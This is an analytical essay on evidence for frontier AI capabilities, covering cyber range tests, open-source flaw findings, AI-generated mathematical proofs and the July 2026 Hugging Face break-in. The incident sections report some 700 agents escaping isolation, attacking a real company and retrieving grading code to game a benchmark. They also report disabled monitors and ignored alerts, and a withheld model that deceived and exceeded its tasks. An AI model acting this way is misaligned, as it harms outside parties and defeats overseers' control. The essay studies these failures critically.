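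In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in three of ten, and with so few attempts the increase could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished that range before.

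### The December tests

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a deliberate weak path for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, explains that Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no such path.

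| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports these figures and gives the fastest run as 5 hours and 18 minutes. Twelve successes in twelve runs would have had less than a 5 percent chance if the model's true success rate were below about 78 percent, though they don't prove that it always succeeds. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer, so its specialists had underestimated how fast the models would improve.

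OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. There were again no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. So the results are evidence of what the models can do under favorable conditions, but they don't show what a criminal could do with the version on sale.

Judging by the December tests, at least one of OpenAI's warnings wasn't hype. In August, the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It defines this as being able, without human help, either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. The August statement would be hard to prove wrong, but OpenAI later took the view that both Astra models meet the threshold, and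 Constantin reports that AISI considered its results consistent with that view.

Yet OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical on the day it launched. In April, Anthropic withheld a model that completed a much easier range three times in ten. The two companies may have different standards, or OpenAI may have better safeguards than Anthropic had in April. In either case, a company's decision to withhold a model as too dangerous is a poor measure of the model's ability, and a model that is for sale isn't necessarily weak.

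### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's other main claim was that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in real software. It keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. Garrity has been checking the ledger, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is his harshest assessment so far. The next table combines his figures, based on the ledger as of November 2, with the breakdown in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

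| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings claimed | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger, which recorded only 15 new fixes in that time. VulnCheck also counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the standard public catalog of software flaws, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. It knew of attackers exploiting only two of those flaws.

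People have not yet examined most of the 37,966 flaws, so the low number of fixes (217) does not show that the rest were imaginary. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and that the company didn't have enough people to check the rest. Once staff have checked a candidate, the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to check it again and write a fix. A shortage of human attention similarly delayed AI-written code in companies.

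Garrity's doubts about accuracy are harder to answer. According to the ledger, 94.2 percent of findings are real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had looked at 34 of them by early November. He found that 19 weren't security flaws, confirmed six as low severity, and hadn't yet decided on the other nine. So at most 15 of the 34 were real. This is only one project, and it may be unusually well checked. Anthropic had also begun to send unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything, and the 94.2 percent presumably describes reviewed findings. But even if both figures are correct, a maintainer who expects 94 good reports in 100 because of the ledger will be disappointed.

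The ledger also leaves out a large part of the program. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly fix flaws in their own products, and these flaws never appear in the ledger. Anthropic said that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, according to Davison (2026) in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. Outsiders can't check that number, so it should be trusted about as much as any other company statement.

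Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, perhaps because most are trivial, as Garrity suspects. But a low number would also be expected if the project succeeded, since its purpose was to find flaws before attackers did. On balance, the public record supports the claim that Anthropic's models can find real flaws in large numbers, probably thousands. It doesn't yet show that many of them were serious, or that the project has made open-source software much safer.

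### Attacks outside the laboratory

If AI had made hacking much easier, there would probably be more attacks. On November 3, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Companies were finding far more flaws in their software, but experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

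Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers' tools were faster, cheaper and more persistent than human attackers, but also noisy and easy to detect. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

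Skeptics can fairly cite this against the more dramatic warnings from April, since organizations that installed updates and protected passwords were mostly fine. But it is weak evidence about the strongest models, because the attackers mainly relied on cheap open models or illegally resold access. They did not use Mythos Preview, or Astra with its safeguards off. Anthropic and others may also have delayed the rise in attacks by restricting access, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

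The NCSC's tone changed in December, when it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI published its results. The post is consistent with what the agency had said a week earlier, in November, because it was then describing what criminals were doing, while the December tests concerned what the best models could do if somebody removed their safeguards.

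### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

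OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is a poor fit for the theory of marketing by fear. Calling a model too powerful for the public is flattering, but few customers want an agent that is dishonest and ignores its instructions. OpenAI also gave up a planned release while its rivals were still selling their models, although the delay to its next release was short, since it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision therefore seems good evidence that the model had a real problem. It is much weaker evidence that the model was unusually capable, because a mediocre model can also deceive people and exceed its instructions.

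### What anonymous insiders can establish

Mills (2026) made a broader claim in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in Axios on November 24. More than two dozen sources told her that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. They said the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some people wanted to stop training new ones. The sources also said that the models were hard to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning.

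Many sources can establish that there is a debate and that more than one or two people are worried. The companies' replies support this. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if that put it at a disadvantage. In the replies as Mills quotes them, neither company denies that stronger models exist.

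The sources can't establish how capable the models are. "Far more powerful" could mean a time horizon twice as long or ten times as long, and the article gives no test scores. Two dozen people also can't show what most of the staff believe, since both companies employ thousands, and alarmed employees have more reason to call a reporter than others do.

Having many sources also adds less evidence than it seems to, because colleagues see the same demonstrations and talk to each other. Independent reports from 24 people, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, would together raise even odds to about 17,000 to 1. But if the sources are all repeating impressions of the same few internal results, their reports may be worth little more than two or three independent ones.

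The employees' motives are mixed. Those who own shares gain if the public thinks their company has extraordinary models, but would probably lose if it stopped releasing them. Several also criticized their own executives, which people trying to promote their employer don't usually do. On the other hand, anonymous sources risk little by being wrong, because nobody can hold the statement against them. Parekh suggests the warnings may also serve to slow the industry down when governments won't. People could exaggerate for that reason too, even if they sincerely believe in the danger.

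He also points out that insiders use far more computing power than customers do. In one research run at Anthropic, a model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. He estimates that a subscriber who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time. So part of what amazes insiders may be how much computing power they can use on a problem, and some customers could get closer to their results by spending more on a public model.

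Outsiders have better evidence of an unreleased model's abilities when it produces something they can examine. For example, Axios reports that an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

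## Mathematical results from unreleased models

A mathematical proof is unusually strong evidence about a model that outsiders can't use, because they can check the proof without trusting the company that made the model. Checking a proof is also usually much easier than finding one. Similarly, finding the two whole numbers that multiply to make 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 and 97 do. Since July 2025, unreleased models have produced proofs ranging from solutions to competition problems to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

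A valid proof establishes that a theorem is true, but it doesn't show who had the ideas, what the search cost or how many other problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders still mostly depend on the companies for that information.

### From competition problems to research

In July 2025, an experimental model from OpenAI matched Google DeepMind's gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without the internet or other tools. Three former medalists graded its proofs, which were then posted online.

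Olympiad problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that good research takes months or years. Litt thought the obstacles to AI doing such research included poor long-term planning, inconsistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, and that many of these also kept AI from doing other jobs.

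The first attempts at research problems were hard to judge. First Proof, a February 2026 challenge, set ten questions whose authors had found but not published the answers. OpenAI believed that an unreleased model might have solved five. But The Stack reports that OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model along the way, which the rules didn't allow, and hadn't kept clear records. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

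In May, an unreleased model disproved a famous geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems. On August 28, the company began training another model. By September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that model had resolved more than 100 open problems as well as the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

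### What Lean checks

Few people can referee a long proof in a specialized field, so companies increasingly publish proofs in Lean. This is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that readers should still ask four questions about a proof written by AI:

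1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people care about?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean itself?

A computer can't settle the first question. Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous. For instance, if the code covered only values of n that are multiples of four, Lean would accept a proof of something that Fermat himself could prove in the 17th century.

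A person who knows Lean can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement, but some statements are very long. One AI-written library uses about 5,600 lines of definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups.

The second question can be a practical problem. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a much larger machine.

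A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version. The model corrected the factorization without mentioning the change and returned a valid proof. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, where a bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function and the closest Lean version uses five. They claim only that the code doesn't confirm the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. Such mismatches matter to mathematicians who want to learn from OpenAI's paper, but much less for judging capability, because a model that produces a valid formal proof has proved the theorem even if the accompanying text contains errors.

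### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model solved or advanced 372 of them, or about 9 percent. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6 percent of the 4,000.

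The low rate doesn't make the successes less real, because nobody writes a valid 60-page proof by luck, however many problems they try. The rate measures how often the model made progress on this set of problems with roughly this much computing. A mathematician who brought the model a similar problem could expect progress about one time in 11, far less often than she would guess from the successes alone. The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI picked. The company had earlier announced a rate of 45 percent, perhaps on an easier selection.

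The three withdrawn papers are 0.4 percent of the total, but this counts only the errors that people found within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for research at this level. Other papers in the release also depend on one another. The solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results that nobody had yet confirmed.

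About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, by Buzzard's count. OpenAI said it had formalized 300 main results among the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42 percent, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Neither figure measures how many papers are correct, because a paper without code may be sound, and in about 38 of the 290 cases with code that Buzzard describes, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. In mid-November, people still hadn't systematically run Buzzard's tests on the release, though he had no reason to expect failures. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

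The results were cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. That average covers only the successes. If each failed attempt cost as much, OpenAI spent about 11 times that amount per result, or between $1,100 and $11,000, which is still little for a research result.

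The average probably doesn't apply to the most striking paper, which OpenAI didn't produce by its standard procedure. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, holds that all its nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The October paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved any such bound below 1.

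The cost of the August results is less clear. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the total tokens needed would cost roughly $2,000, while Willison (2026) took this to mean up to $2,000 per problem. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success.

### How people read the October release

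Some enthusiasts exaggerated the results. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) called the release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics and wrote that each of the 722 papers solved a famous problem. The papers covered only 372 problems, and the model fully solved fewer than two thirds of them. Leech and colleagues give a more useful measure of importance. The apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics, though the ranking is only as good as the models' judgment.

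The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that people who harp on this misunderstand mathematics, because new ideas become useful once somebody understands them. He may well be right, but so far the release is evidence of capability rather than economic effect.

Only 78 of the 372 results in the October release were counterexamples, which makes it hard to maintain that AI is good at finding counterexamples but not at building general arguments. Skeptics might have suspected this after the Erdős result in May, when Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* relayed Cal Newport's observation that the model had helped to find a counterexample.

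Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the model's design, training or failure rate. He was too hasty about the last, because OpenAI had published the number of problems it attempted. But much of his complaint stands. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how typical those ten are or how people helped with the rest.

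Other critics objected to how OpenAI behaved. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports complaints in August that the company didn't follow the academic standards it would expect of human researchers. Sizov's *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (2026) reports that in September an advisory group of nine mathematicians made requests of AI companies, the first of which was to stop testing their in-house models on hard mathematical problems. OpenAI continued. These are serious complaints about credit and the health of the profession, but they aren't evidence that the company's model is less capable.

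### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Harvard who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and almost all of them are wrong. Experts took about a day to become certain that this proof was right.

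They could do this because Alpöge had published it as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers answered Buzzard's four questions. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Lean's standard library before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement. Several different checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. Using several checkers was worthwhile because a bug had been found in Lean's kernel earlier in the year.

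By contrast, a proof that appeared on the same day was written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that within about eight hours of the draft's release, several people had used AI models to find apparent problems in it.

Alpöge's proof has no written version that a person could read. He said it ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distill the ideas.

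It's also unclear how much of the achievement was Claude's. Torres summarizes a Quanta report that Alpöge, an expert in the field, guided the model through months of repeated attempts. The proof is excellent evidence of what such an expert can do with an unreleased model, given enough time, but weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. The October results are better evidence of that because a single prompt leaves little room for human help, though most of the theorems are less important.

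### From mathematics to other work

Based on the October release, the economist Joshua Gans expects nearly every knowledge worker to face similar disruption "over the next year or so" (*OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*, 2026). This follows only if the mathematical ability carries over to quite different work.

The way OpenAI says it trained its models is one reason to expect their gains in mathematics to carry over to other fields. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the 2025 result didn't come from narrow methods built for the task. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* adds that the core team was only three people, who spent two months on the final push, and that their methods could improve reasoning in several fields. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word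 for this, but if it is true, the training might also help with law or accounting, unlike the training of a chess program.

Litt's list of obstacles also suggests that some of the progress in mathematics will transfer to other jobs. If many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing both research mathematics and other jobs, some of them must have shrunk now that it does research mathematics. The models presumably keep a long argument consistent much better than they did in 2025. But unclear rewards may be as big an obstacle as ever, since few tasks have a clearer reward than a proof that either works or doesn't. Marcus similarly suggests that OpenAI may just have made clever use of Lean and artificial training data, "with no generality whatsoever".

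Failed attempts also do unusually little harm in mathematics. OpenAI could discard about 3,600 of them and still have a historic set of results. If a law firm's AI drafted 4,000 contracts and got 372 right, the firm would have to pay lawyers to read all 4,000 to find the good ones, and would probably go back to writing contracts without AI.

The relevance of these results to other work depends heavily on how OpenAI separated the model's successes from its failures. OpenAI can't have relied on Lean alone, because more than half of the manuscripts had no code. If the model recognized most of its own failures, that ability would be valuable in almost any job. There is some precedent for this, as OpenAI's Olympiad team said that its model responded that it couldn't solve the hardest problem instead of inventing an answer. If staff mathematicians did the sorting, the results are much weaker evidence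 about other work.

These results also barely test whether a model can choose a good research question. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* pointed out in 2025 that existing tests couldn't measure whether a model makes interesting conjectures or carries a technique from one field to another. The October papers provide some evidence on techniques, since the one on the zeta function combined two existing methods. But the model was answering questions that mathematicians had already judged worth asking.

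GPT-6 Astra is the best available test of whether a model's mathematical results predict its other abilities, because outsiders could try it on other tasks once it was released. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that an internal version produced the August results before OpenAI released the model in September. Astra did very well at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games and broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every attempt. It was therefore correct to infer from the mathematics that Astra would be good at other tasks a computer can score. But in Epoch AI's trial of its own staff's work, Astra fell short of the standard for an employee, as did every other model.

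Suppose an investor sees a 20 percent chance that some unreleased model can do most office research unaided. She thinks a model with that ability has a 90 percent chance of producing mathematical results like October's, and a model without it has a 45 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the results should raise her estimate from 20 to 33 percent. Astra is a reason to think that 45 percent is too low, since it solved old problems and still made mistakes that no competent employee would make. If she uses 75 percent instead, the same results raise her estimate only to 23 percent.

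## Disclosed incidents as evidence of capability

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to hack practice targets, but not Hugging Face. Some people took the break-in as proof that AI was more capable than they had thought, and others as proof that OpenAI was careless. There is good evidence for both conclusions. The incident is much weaker evidence of how often AI agents would do such a thing in ordinary use.

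### Four things that people confuse

A mathematical proof is evidence of what a model can do. An incident also depends on what the model tends to do, how good the safeguards are and how much damage follows. For a single run of an AI system, these combine roughly as follows:

expected harm = (chance it tries) × (chance it would succeed if nothing stopped it) × (chance the safeguards fail) × (damage if it succeeds)

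Suppose one company's model tries to break out of its test environment once in 1,000 runs, and would succeed half the time if nothing stopped it. Another company's model tries once in 100 runs but would succeed only one time in 20. If both companies' safeguards fail one time in ten, each will average one breakout per 20,000 runs. An outsider who knows only this rate can't tell that the first model is ten times as likely to succeed when it tries.

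A single well-documented success shows that the system could perform the task under those conditions. A year without disclosed incidents is much weaker evidence that it couldn't, because a capable model may not have tried, or the safeguards may have worked.

### How the facts came out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit software flaws. The company had reduced the models' usual refusals to help with hacking so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said the models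 had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions.

In early August, OpenAI staff gave more details at the security conference Black Hat. They traced the break-in's origins to May 7, two months earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that a few days before the attack, the agents had overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and caused an outage.

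On August 26, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published the results of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

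METR's account of the motive also differs from OpenAI's first one. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted clues about how ExploitGym scored its tasks. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the attack did not improve their scores.

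Further details came out in November. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

### What the agents could do

The agents found and used previously unknown flaws in software at both companies. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's production machines and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of them.

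The attack on Hugging Face is in one respect stronger evidence than the AI Security Institute's April tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which used simulated networks without defenders. Hugging Face was a real company with a security team, which detected and stopped the attack, but only after the agents had got far into its systems. It is harder to judge how its defences compared with those of a large bank, for example.

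The agents also had more resources than most attackers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and those behind most of the attack used a very large amount of reasoning. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time to work. The attack is therefore evidence of what hundreds of agents can do with a frontier laboratory's computing budget, and someone with an ordinary subscription could not expect the same from one agent.

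Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued in July that the attack seemed to meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The agents had needed no human help, but the part of the definition that Platformer quoted requires flaws in many well-protected systems. The attack involved one package-management service and one hosting platform, which is hardly many. The institute's later tests of the Astra models are better evidence that OpenAI's models have reached that level.

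### What the agents tended to do

If "tens of thousands" of agents means 30,000, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were about 2 percent of them. But METR found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined in. Participation was therefore far more common among agents in contact with others who were attacking. Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical".

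Both percentages come from unusual conditions, with impossible tasks, reduced refusals and a main model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If 2 percent of unprotected runs led to such behavior, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.02 percent, or 200 cases in a million similar tasks.

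METR couldn't run its own experiments on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. It also didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because that was outside the scope it had agreed with OpenAI.

### How weak the safeguards were

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the outage on July 4, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal service. They fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face began within days, but OpenAI didn't notice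 suspicious activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

OpenAI had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This may slightly overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

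Outside experts also criticized the design of the test environment. Jason Keirstead, a security executive quoted by The Stack, said the agents' access to the service through which they escaped was "entirely unnecessary". The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such a hacking incident.

### How much harm followed

The agents did little damage given how much access they had. They obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. They also got into four accounts on other online services. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected. The incident also led OpenAI to pause training of models meant for release.

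The harm was small partly because the agents were looking for clues about a test. Criminals with the same access could have done far more damage to Hugging Face's users, so the damage understates what the agents were able to do. Inferring the agents' intentions from their ability, however, could make them seem more malicious than they were. Experts told Fortune in July that the incident was far from the worst misbehavior that safety researchers worry about.

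### Readings of the break-in

Many of the early reactions appear in Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, and in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. The table compares four of these reactions.

| Reading | Who offered it | In their words | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of advanced ability | Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive | "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" | Capability |
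| Warning shot | OpenAI | "take dangerous actions that no human directed" | Capability and tendency |
| Negligence | Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits | "a containment failure with the safeties turned off" | Safeguards |
| Publicity | Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher | "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" | OpenAI's announcement |

Delangue and Guido can both be right, since a badly guarded model can also be very capable. Klonick, a law professor, goes too far in concluding that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". OpenAI did leave its monitors off and ignore warnings, but the agents also had to find flaws that neither company knew about.

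People with very different aims have treated the attack as a warning shot. OpenAI used the phrase while promising better safeguards, and said other companies' models would soon be as capable. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, cited the attack when he renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligence.

Some people who call the incident publicity mean that OpenAI staged the attack, which is very unlikely. Alderson points out in *The first known runaway AI agent* that Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did and had also reported the attack to law enforcement. Others mean that OpenAI presented a real failure to its own advantage, and they have a better case. Klonick notes that OpenAI emphasized how capable and determined the models were in its July announcement and said little about negligence. Heather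 Ceylan, the head of security at the software company Box, thought the story was "a little too clean" because both companies came out looking good.

According to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru also called the announcement a "masterclass in branding and marketing". But she thought it underplayed how serious the matter was, so not every critic of the marketing believed OpenAI had exaggerated. The August reports would be poor advertising because they describe ignored alerts and a nonexistent scoring check.

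### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI ignored clear signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that the company's practices amount to a public nuisance (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

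A court has not yet decided whether the attack was legally foreseeable. The missed alerts support California's case, although OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the message board meant.

How much people should have learned from the attack also depends on how likely they had thought it was. If a person gave an event probability P, seeing it happen can multiply her belief in any explanation by at most 1/P. Suppose an engineer who knew about the earlier break-ins thought there was an 80 percent chance that agents would reach another company once the tests restarted. When they did, her belief that the models were exceptionally capable could rise by at most a quarter, for example from 60 to 75 percent. A member of the public who had thought such an attack only 5 percent likely could multiply her belief by up to 20. The July news was so surprising to outsiders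 partly because OpenAI hadn't told them what happened in May and June.

### The PHP flaws

In October, another incident caused much more alarm than harm. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

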